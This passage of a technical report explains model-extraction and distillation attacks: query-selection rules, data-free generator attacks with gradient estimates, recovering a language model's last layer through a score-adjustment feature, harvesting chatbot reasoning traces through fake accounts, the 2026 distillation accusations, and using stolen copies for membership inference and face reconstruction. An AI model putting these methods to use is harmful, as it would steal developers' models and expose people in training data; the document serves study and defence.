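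### Choosing the most informative queries

Active learning means choosing which examples to label when labels are expensive. Pal and colleagues used it to remove the need for sorted images. Their copier has a pool of 120,000 unsorted ImageNet pictures, or 89,000 samples of Wikipedia text if the target classifies text. The copier first sends the target a random batch. In each later round, the surrogate classifies the rest of the pool without querying the target, and the copier applies a rule to the surrogate's answers to pick the next batch for the target.

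They compared random choice of inputs with several selection rules. The uncertainty rule picks the inputs for which the surrogate's confidence values are most evenly spread. The diversity rule picks inputs whose confidence values are as different as possible from those of inputs already in the training set. The boundary rule picks images that the surrogate would label differently after a very small change to the image. Because images near a boundary can be near-duplicates, they also tested a combination of the last two rules, which shortlists images near a boundary and then selects a varied subset.

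The table gives each surrogate's fidelity when the target returned only labels. The surrogates had the same design as their targets.

| Target | 100,000 random-noise inputs | 30,000 inputs, random choice | 30,000 inputs, best rule | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20.6% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 76.8% | 78.4% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | 45.5% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 93.7% |
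| Film reviews, single sentences | 75.8% | 82.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Film reviews, full length | 53.2% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| News topics | 35.5% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 90.1% |

The source of the queries affects fidelity far more than the rule for choosing among them. Replacing noise with real pictures or text raised fidelity by 7 to 77 points, even with fewer than a third as many queries. Choosing those queries by the best rule instead of at random added another 1 to 4 points. A copier should expect a smaller gain from using a rule, because no rule was best in every case and she can't know in advance which one will be. The uncertainty rule was sometimes worse than random choice.

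Noise fails because the target gives almost all of it the same few labels. The surrogate then sees hardly any examples of the others.

### Generating queries without any data

Some models are valuable because nobody else has similar data. In 2020, two teams found ways to copy image classifiers without using any real images (Kariyappa and colleagues; Truong, Walls and colleagues, *Data-Free Model Extraction*). Both use a generator, a network that turns random numbers into an image. The copier trains the generator to produce images on which the surrogate and the target disagree, and trains the surrogate to match the target on those images. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to find new images that expose the surrogate's remaining errors.

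To train the generator, the copier needs to know how changing an image would change the disagreement. That depends on the target's parameters, which she can't see. She can estimate it by moving the image x a tiny distance ε in a random direction u, querying the target again and measuring how much the disagreement L has changed:

estimate = d · (L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε · u

Here d is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Averaging over several directions improves the estimate. The copier makes this estimate for the image and calculates the rest from the generator's parameters, because estimating the effect of those millions of parameters directly would take far too many queries.

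Even so, the estimates use much of the query budget. Kariyappa and colleagues used ten directions, so each image in a generator update took 11 queries. Each round had one generator update and five surrogate updates, all with batches of 128 images, for a total of 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries. Less than a third of these trained the surrogate directly. Truong and colleagues used a single direction, which raised the share to five sevenths. Although one direction gives a very poor estimate, it was enough to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10 million queries, whereas ten directions took 20 million.

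Truong and colleagues also changed the measure of disagreement. A common measure, closely related to cross-entropy, gives the generator hardly any signal once the surrogate nearly matches the target, so they instead added up the absolute differences between the two models' raw scores. The target doesn't return raw scores, but the copier can recover them by taking the logarithm of each confidence value and subtracting the average of the logarithms. For example, raw scores of 2 and −2 give confidence values of 0.982 and 0.018. The logarithms of these values are −0.018 and −4.018, and subtracting their average, −2.018, gives 2 and −2 again. This method works if the raw scores average about zero, as they did in the three network designs the researchers checked. Changing the measure raised the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%.

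That result took 20 million queries to a target with 95.5% accuracy. For a classifier of photographed house numbers, 2 million queries produced a surrogate with 95.2% accuracy, compared with the target's 96.2%. House numbers are an easy case, though, since a surrogate trained on pure noise reached 84%.

Kariyappa and colleagues report an even closer copy on CIFAR-10, with 89.9% accuracy against the target's 92.3% after 30 million queries. Truong and colleagues could not reproduce this. Their implementation reached only 45.6%, and they say the method's inventors declined to share their code. They also used a different target and a smaller query budget, which may explain the lower accuracy. Their own figures leave out the queries needed to find good settings, and they say the results can be sensitive to those settings.

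A copier who has a little real data needs far fewer of these queries. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave the copier 100 of the target's training images, she needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries, and the surrogates reached 97 to 100% of their targets' accuracy.

Later work has reduced the number of queries needed when starting without data. *CaBaGe* (2024) uses several generators instead of one, balances the categories and selects which generated images to send to the target. When only a few queries were allowed, it beat two earlier methods on all seven image datasets tested, by up to 26% on a subset of ImageNet. It also beat one of those methods when the target returned only labels.

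### How much the copier already had

Several of these methods have been used on CIFAR-10, so their costs can be compared, but only roughly because the targets and surrogates differed. The prices assume Google's 2016 minimum of 50 cents per 1,000 queries.

| Experiment | What the copier started with | Queries | Price | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed method, run by Kariyappa and colleagues | 100 suitable images | 6,400 | $3.20 | 92.3% | 25.1% |
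| Unrelated photographs, run by Atli and colleagues | 100,000 ImageNet images and a pre-trained network | 100,000 | $50 | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| Generator, Truong and colleagues | No images | 20 million | $10,000 | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Generator, Kariyappa and colleagues | No images | 30 million | $15,000 | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Guessed labels, Jagielski and colleagues | The target's 50,000 training images, without labels | 250 | 13 cents | 95.8% | 88.0% |
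| Guessed labels, Jagielski and colleagues | The same | 4,000 | $2 | 95.8% | 93.3% |

The last two rows use semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The copier gets the target's answers for 250 images. The surrogate trains on these answers and on the labels it predicts for the remaining images, with safeguards against overconfidence in those predictions. Without the unlabelled images, 250 queries gave an accuracy of only 53%.

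A copier with no data can need 80,000 times as many queries as one with suitable images to reach about the same accuracy. The surrogate's accuracy also depends heavily on which images are used. Truong and colleagues copied their CIFAR-10 classifier with three other sets of images. A related collection of small photographs gave a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy, while house numbers gave at most 66.6% and handwritten digits at most 37.2%.

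*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the reported success of model extraction comes mostly from data the copier already had, and that researchers have greatly overestimated these attacks. An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues supports this. Their target was trained on a private set of a billion Instagram images and labelled 84.2% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. The copier sent it about 130,000 ImageNet pictures and trained a surrogate on the answers, again with help from unlabelled images. The best surrogate reached 64.5%, only two percentage points more than the 62.5% from the same procedure with ImageNet's own labels, which are free.

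The argument is weaker when the copier has inputs but no cheap way to label them. The rival lender, for example, would otherwise have to lend money to find out who repays. The argument also doesn't explain the generator experiments, where the copier started without any images and the surrogate learned everything it knew about the task from the target.

### Why training doesn't give an exact copy

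Jagielski and colleagues tested how faithful a surrogate can be when the copier has every advantage. They trained ten surrogates for each setting on one fixed set of answers from a classifier of clothing pictures, and measured how often the surrogates agreed with one another. Training runs differ by chance because the parameters start at random values, the examples arrive in random order and the graphics processors introduce tiny differences. With the starting values and the order fixed, the surrogates agreed on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 65.7% of random noise images. When all three factors varied, they agreed on 93.4% and 60.2%.

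When two surrogates trained on the same answers disagree on an input, the difference is due to chance, and at most one of them can match the target. The researchers conclude that even a copier with the target's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity. Two surrogates that disagree on 6.6% of inputs could still each match the target on 96.7%, so the limit isn't strict. But a target produced by the same kind of training is in effect another random draw, so there is little reason to expect surrogates to agree with it more than with each other.

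The ceiling also depends on the task. The clothing classifier was only about 90% accurate. The house-number classifier was 97.4% accurate, and the researchers' own semi-supervised surrogate reached 97.6% fidelity to it with 4,000 queries.

They also prove that some networks are practically impossible to copy exactly from their outputs. A network only 30 units wide can return zero for every image except those in which ten pixels have particular values. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10^24 combinations, and in the worst case the copier would have to try a large share of them to find the right one. Such a network is artificial, and a surrogate that always returned zero would match it on almost all ordinary images. The proof matters to someone who needs to know how the target behaves on rare inputs, because no number of ordinary queries can rule out a hidden exception.

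### What happens under worse conditions

Atli and colleagues asked how well copying with unrelated photographs works when the copier has fewer advantages. They first reduced the target's answers to labels alone:

| Target | Surrogate's accuracy, from confidence values | Surrogate's accuracy, from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, 256 kinds | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds, 200 species | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs, 43 types | 92.4% | 91.6% |
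| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease, 5 classes | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Four of the five surrogates were weaker than in the researchers' first experiment even with full confidence values, so the differences between the columns are more useful than the figures themselves. Atli and colleagues attribute the losses to the number of categories, since a label leaves out more when there are more alternatives. That explanation fits the results for objects and birds but not for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 surrogate lost 17.5 points, while the traffic-sign surrogate lost less than one point with four times as many categories.

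Many services return something in between, such as the ten or twenty most likely labels with their confidence values. Atli and colleagues expected this to weaken the attack too. But in the ImageNet experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the attack worked almost equally well whether the target returned all 1,000 confidence values or only the top five. The attacker in that experiment had pictures of the kind the target was built to classify, and most of the confidence for such pictures probably falls on a few labels. For unrelated pictures, the confidence may be spread over more labels, and returning only the top few would then lose more information.

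Poorly chosen queries reduce a surrogate's accuracy even more than missing confidence values do. When Atli and colleagues used retina scans to copy the other four classifiers, the surrogates' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%. Gaps in an otherwise good set of queries cause smaller errors, concentrated in the categories that are poorly covered. Few ImageNet pictures led the CIFAR-10 classifier to answer "horse" or "deer", and the surrogate fell furthest behind the target in those two categories. It recognised 79% of horses, compared with the target's 96%. For cars, the figures were 95% and 97%.

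The copier also has to guess a design for the surrogate, but the choice has a fairly small effect. For text, Pal and colleagues paired two quite different kinds of network as target and surrogate, and fidelity stayed between 85% and 93% in every combination. Atli and colleagues' surrogate lost only about five points on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 when they switched it to another pre-trained design.

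The results were much worse when the target's owner had trained a smaller network from scratch. The surrogate then reached 54.5% against the target's 91.5% for traffic signs, and 61.4% against 84.5% for CIFAR-10. Changing the surrogate's design again made little difference, so a mismatch between the two designs can't be the whole explanation. The first set of targets and their surrogates had all started from networks trained on ImageNet, which may have made them easier to match. If so, the best results with unrelated photographs apply mainly to classifiers built on a public network, which is a common and cheap way to build one.

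### Longer inputs, such as audio

All the targets in these experiments classified images or text, so their query counts are only a rough guide to audio. Kariyappa and colleagues found that the number of queries needed for a given accuracy seems to grow with the size of the input and the difficulty of the task. One second of speech, recorded at the common rate of 16,000 samples per second, contains five times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 photograph. Even if 20 million queries were enough for one-second clips, they would add up to 231 days of audio. If the service charged by the minute or limited how much audio a customer could upload, copying it with a generator would be impractical.

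Real recordings look more promising. A set of 30,000 ten-second clips lasts 83 hours, and someone copying a speech recogniser could plausibly collect that much from public sources. They might also learn more from each query than the image experiments suggest, because the recogniser returns a sequence of words for the surrogate to match. Experiments on audio would be needed to show whether this makes up for the longer inputs.

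## Copying commercial language models

A chatbot can answer with several pages of text, so a copier can learn far more from each query than it would from a single label. The copier's goal is usually different too, because a company with its own language model has little use for a replica of another, but may want that model's skill at writing code or solving maths problems.

### A label for every token

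A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 of them, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The copier collects prompts and answers, then trains her own model to predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the tokens before it. The training loop is the one used for classifiers, with the loss added up over the whole answer:

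loss = −(ln s1 + ln s2 + … + ln sn)

Here s1 to sn are the probabilities that her model gives to the tokens in the target's answer. If an answer has three tokens and her model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61 = 2.41. Most of the loss comes from the third token, which has the lowest probability. An answer of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 labels, although many of them are easy to predict and improve the model little.

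Someone copying a black-box classifier usually gets only its labels. Distillation, as Hinton and colleagues described it, also uses the probabilities of the answers the larger model did not choose. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo language models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services don't return enough information for that. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what people now call distillation.

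The most useful text for training a copy is often text that the developer would prefer to hide. Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A trace shows how to reach an answer, so it is good training material, and some developers now show users only a summary of it.

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". They don't expect the student to match the teacher outside the chosen skills, so they usually score it on accuracy rather than fidelity.

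### Early results, 2020 to 2024

In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) copied models built on BERT, a language model that Google published. Developers can train BERT further to classify sentences or find answers in a passage, but it doesn't write text. The researchers queried the target models with strings of random words, then repeated the attack with text from Wikipedia.

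| Task | Queries | Target's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 67,349 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |

Noise had worked much less well for Pal and colleagues. Krishna and colleagues probably did better because they started their copies from BERT, as the targets' builders had. BERT had already been trained on English text, so the copies had only to learn the task. The queries would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

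In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had hardly improved on tests of knowledge and ability. Training had made their answers sound confident and well organised, and the raters often missed the factual errors.

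In the same experiments, imitation worked when the training examples resembled the test questions. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before training and 15% after training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers trained it on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated examples similar to the test questions, it scored 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

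In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues returned to recovering exact parameters. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of h numbers into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h lists.

Suppose h is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens. Two prompts produce the scores (1, 2, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 3, 3), and a third produces (4, 5, 9, 3), which is twice the first list plus the second. Because h is 2, every other list will also be a combination of the first two. Someone who doesn't know h can find it by collecting enough lists and counting how many are linearly independent. Those independent lists also determine the layer's weights, except for an ambiguity that outputs can't resolve.

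The attack recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and showed that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers also found h for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. They relied on a feature that let customers adjust the scores of individual tokens, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The attack did not produce a working chatbot, because one layer can't write text by itself.

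### What students gain from stronger models

Recent experiments show large gains in particular skills. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on the output of three commercial models and tested it on school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
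| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The jump on school problems overstates how much arithmetic the student learned. A starting score below 1% suggests that the untrained model often failed to answer in the format the test required. Training on final answers alone can fix the format, but it also teaches the model to answer without writing out any steps. Some of the later gain probably came from learning to write out steps it could already do. On the harder problems, training on traces added only 1 to 5 percentage points over training on final answers alone.

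A developer can also distil its own models, which it can access without limits. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

For narrow tasks, a student model can match its teachers. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) is about predicting which parts of a document readers will pay attention to. The researchers used about 50,000 requests to have five commercial models score 10,000 documents, then trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on the combined scores. It performed as well as the best of the five, though slightly worse than all five combined. A student with 150 million parameters did worse than the best teacher.

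Writing software is a broader skill, and the student's own abilities matter a lot there. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) trained a model on 5,016 public records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working on programming tasks. The model then solved 48.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, compared with Claude's 62.3%. Another model, less than half its size, trained on the same records and solved 40.2%, so Claude's answers can't explain the 8-point difference between the two students.

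The quality of the records also matters. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used the known correct fix for each fault to steer the teacher towards short, well-grounded solutions. Students trained on just 1,800 of these records solved up to 10.8 percentage points more problems than students trained on records filtered only by whether the fix worked.

A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that models with 235 and 671 billion parameters often taught students less well than one with 32 billion. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) found that stronger teachers generally helped capable students, but a model that had already learned from DeepSeek's R1 performed slightly worse than the original base model after further training on GPT-4 or Gemini output.

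Students can also pick up a teacher's style before its ability, as models trained to imitate ChatGPT did. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a student that could solve 40% of a set of olympiad problems dropped to between 15 and 25% within ten training steps. It had adopted the teacher's long, self-correcting style but still got most of its answers wrong. It needed 30 to 55 steps to get back to 40%, and then began to improve on that score.

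### The accusations of 2026

Around the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported attacks of this kind, and Google described one that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In a later memo, the White House blamed foreign entities, mostly in China, for industrial-scale campaigns.

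Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it alleged that three Chinese laboratories had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added counts for five companies, totaling about 190 million exchanges. The daily averages below are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

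| Company | Alleged in February | Alleged in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
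| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | | |

Moonshot's total is higher than DeepSeek's only because Anthropic counted Moonshot's exchanges for three months and DeepSeek's for two weeks. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic put Alibaba's exchanges at 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). That period overlaps with the September count, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

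Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It alleges that the laboratories accessed it through resellers and networks of fake accounts, some set up with stolen payment details. It also accuses SenseTime, another Chinese company, of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in its February attributions, which it based on network addresses, account data and reports from industry partners. It said that some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check the attributions, because most of the evidence is in the company's own logs.

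### What an exchange count measures

An exchange is one request and its reply, and can range from a line of text to hours of programming work. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. He considered that enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the Olmo 3 team had used 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. On the same assumption about exchange length, the September counts would amount to roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens.

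Not all of these exchanges became training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its replies as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the replies for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba and Xiaomi also had Claude do engineering work, such as building practice environments for their models. These uses could all help a laboratory, but they are not equivalent to training on 190 million answers.

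The experiments give another reason not to treat the counts as a measure of ability gained. A few thousand well-chosen records can noticeably improve a student, and records from an unsuitable teacher can make it worse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says the result also depends on the computing power available to train the student. Anthropic reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Measuring the effect on Qwen or Kimi would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results, which only the companies that built those models could easily do.

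### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and recommend countermeasures to US companies.

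The section on DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies state that the company distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later:

| Model on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | March 2025 |
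| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

None of these can have contributed to the first R1, whose release caused a sensation. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those, but the last three models in the table came out after mid-2025, when the alleged distillation supposedly ended. The list might still be an accurate record of which models DeepSeek queried at some point. But it is poor evidence of what went into the original R1, because only the older GPT models on the list could have been sources for it.

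The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its V3 technical report that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

Two details in the section on Moonshot are also puzzling. One of the models Moonshot allegedly distilled is GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. The agencies also allege that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But Anthropic, whose report came out the same month, knew of only one distillation case involving Fable, Zhipu's abandoned attempt to copy its cybersecurity skills. Moonshot could have obtained Fable's answers in a way Anthropic had not traced, such as buying transcripts, but neither document explains the difference.

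### China's reply and the charge of hypocrisy

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day as baseless. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that companies use worldwide. It accuses Washington of a double standard, since US developers have themselves reported distilling Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appeared in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

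The ministry is right that the practice is common on both sides. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes how CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a research model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also reports that US companies are increasingly distilling Chinese models for their own needs. But DeepSeek publishes V4 Flash openly, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Defending the technique also doesn't address the allegations about false accounts and stolen payment details.

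Another objection is that the accusers built their own models on other people's work. Thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that the company settled their lawsuit in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. According to Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers think it is unethical to train on American models, because American laboratories built those models on freely obtained internet data. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it doesn't affect whether the 190 million exchanges took place.

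### How much the copying helped

Chinese developers almost certainly train on American models' output, since many have published papers about doing so. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

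People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Researchers put the gap at three to six months, and Saif Khan, an analyst in Washington, estimates that it could almost double without distillation.

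Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial. The best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts, so a laboratory can't substitute another model's answers. Distillation can still support this training. In February, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, which is one way to supply the rewards.

ByteDance has voluntarily given up distillation, according to a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase of what its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026. He said that distillation could close the gap with the leaders but would hardly allow ByteDance to overtake them, and he acknowledged that the decision was causing the company to fall behind. Though second-hand, this is the clearest admission from within the Chinese industry that distillation helps.

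A larger test began in October, when Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the reasoning text that distillers extracted from Claude by 90 to 99%, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If Chinese models depend heavily on that text, their progress should slow. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might widen to as much as nine months. But the US government was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed its releases because it didn't have enough of them. Either the safeguards or the chip shortage could therefore explain a wider gap.

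## What a copied model reveals about its training data

Someone who has copied a model can search the copy for traces of the original's training data. But all the copy's information about the bank's 20,000 customers came from the bank's answers, which limits what she can find.

### What the answers let through

The information travels along a chain:

training data → target model → query record → surrogate model

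The query record is the list of inputs the copier sent and the answers she received. Apart from chance and the copier's own data, each link depends only on the one before it. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies to any such chain: processing can lose information about the starting point but never add any. Write I(D; X) for the information that X contains about the training data D, in bits, and A for the copier's own data. Then

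I(D; surrogate) ≤ I(D; query record and A) ≤ I(D; target and A)

Anyone with the query record and the copier's own data could train the surrogate and run any test on it, so no test of the surrogate can reveal information that those two sources don't already contain. The copier's data counts as a source because it may come from the same population as the bank's customers. If she adds her own loan records, the surrogate may learn patterns from them that also hold for the bank's customers.

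A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, so 1,000 labels from the bank's form carry at most 1,000 bits. Recording which of the 20,000 customers repaid could take 20,000 bits. But recording whether most of the customers were men takes only one bit, and 1,000 labels might well contain it.

The inequality doesn't show how easy the information is to find. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, trained image classifiers on 30,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, then trained surrogates on the classifiers' confidence values for 14,725 other photographs. They wanted to know whether the surrogates revealed which photographs were in the first set. To test one photograph, they trained 100 shadow models, half with it and half without, and made a surrogate of each. They then checked whether the real surrogate's confidence on that photograph was closer to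 that of the surrogates whose shadow models had trained on it or to that of the others.

Copying made this membership test less accurate on average, but for 5% of the photographs, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. The outputs for ten photographs were enough to determine with 73% accuracy whether another photograph, of a red parrot, was in the training set. Only two of the ten showed birds. The most informative ones mostly had red tones similar to the parrot's, which a classifier trained on the parrot treated as a slight sign of a bird.

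The researchers also ran a test on the query record alone, and it did worse than the test on the surrogates, which they had trained on that same record. They think training fills in the gaps between queries, which makes the information easier to extract.

### What the copier gains from having a copy

The copier can query her copy for free, and the bank can't see or limit those queries. She can test whether a particular person was in the original model's training set without sending that person's record to the bank. She can also use methods that need white-box access, which she has to the copy.

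Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, measured how much such methods can add by trying to pick out Hispanic people from records with ethnicity removed and counting how many of their 100 most confident guesses were right.

| Method | With 50 records of one's own | With 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from one's own records, without the model | 24% | 62% |
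| Using the model's outputs | 33% | 60% |
| Using the model's parameters | 50% | 64% |

The target's own parameters helped most when the investigator knew little to begin with. But a copy's parameters may be quite different unless the copier recovered the target's by solving equations, so it isn't clear that a white-box method like the one in the 2013 accent study would work on a copy.

### Training images inside the model

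Some models contain actual training records, and an exact copy of such a model contains them too. Kernel logistic regression is an example. Instead of weighting features, it compares the input x with stored training examples x1 to xs:

z = a1·K(x, x1) + a2·K(x, x2) + … + as·K(x, xs) + b

K measures the similarity between two inputs. In the version Tramèr and colleagues tested, it is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Each category's score z has its own weights and constant. Someone solving for the parameters can treat the stored examples as additional unknowns.

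The researchers built a classifier of this kind for handwritten digits, with 20 stored images of 64 pixels each. Its 1,490 unknowns were 1,280 pixel values, 200 weights and 10 constants. Each query returned ten confidence values, so 5,000 queries gave 50,000 equations. The search started from random noise, and the best images it produced clearly resembled individual training digits.

In that attack, the copier knew how many images the model stored. A second classifier stored all 1,257 of its training images, and the researchers copied it with a model that had room for only ten. The recovered images looked like averages of the training images for each digit, and so revealed much less. None of the prediction services the researchers looked at offered kernel logistic regression in 2016, so they demonstrated a possible risk rather than attacking a product.

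Their attack on Amazon's service revealed less about the training data. They had to find the edges of the ranges into which the service split each numerical feature. Each range held the same number of training records, so these edges are statistics of the training set. If a service splits customers' incomes into ten such ranges, for example, the fifth of the nine edges between them is the median income.

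### Reconstructing faces through a copy

Model inversion can work even when the model stores no records. The attacker picks a category and adjusts an input to maximise the model's confidence in that category. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues used this method to reconstruct recognisable faces from a classifier that identified people in photographs. An attacker with the parameters can calculate how to change every pixel, but one with only black-box access has to estimate the changes from thousands of queries, each depending on earlier answers.

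Tramèr and colleagues copied a classifier, then inverted the copy to reconstruct faces from the training data. The classifier was a multiclass logistic regression with 412,160 unknown parameters, trained on photographs of 40 people at 10,304 pixels each. Each query returned 40 confidence values, and they made a close copy using one query for every ten parameters. The faces reconstructed from the copy were visually indistinguishable from those reconstructed with the original classifier's parameters.

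| | Inverting the target through queries | Copying it, then inverting the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for one face | 20,600 | 41,216 |
| Queries for all 40 faces | about 800,000 | 41,216 |
| Time for all 40 faces | 16 hours | about 11 hours |

Recovering a single face by first copying the model takes twice as many queries as attacking the original directly. The two methods take the same number for two faces, and copying takes 95% fewer for 40. The attacker can also send all the copying queries in one batch, because none of them depends on an earlier answer. The savings are consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the copy reduces the number of queries needed without adding information about the faces.

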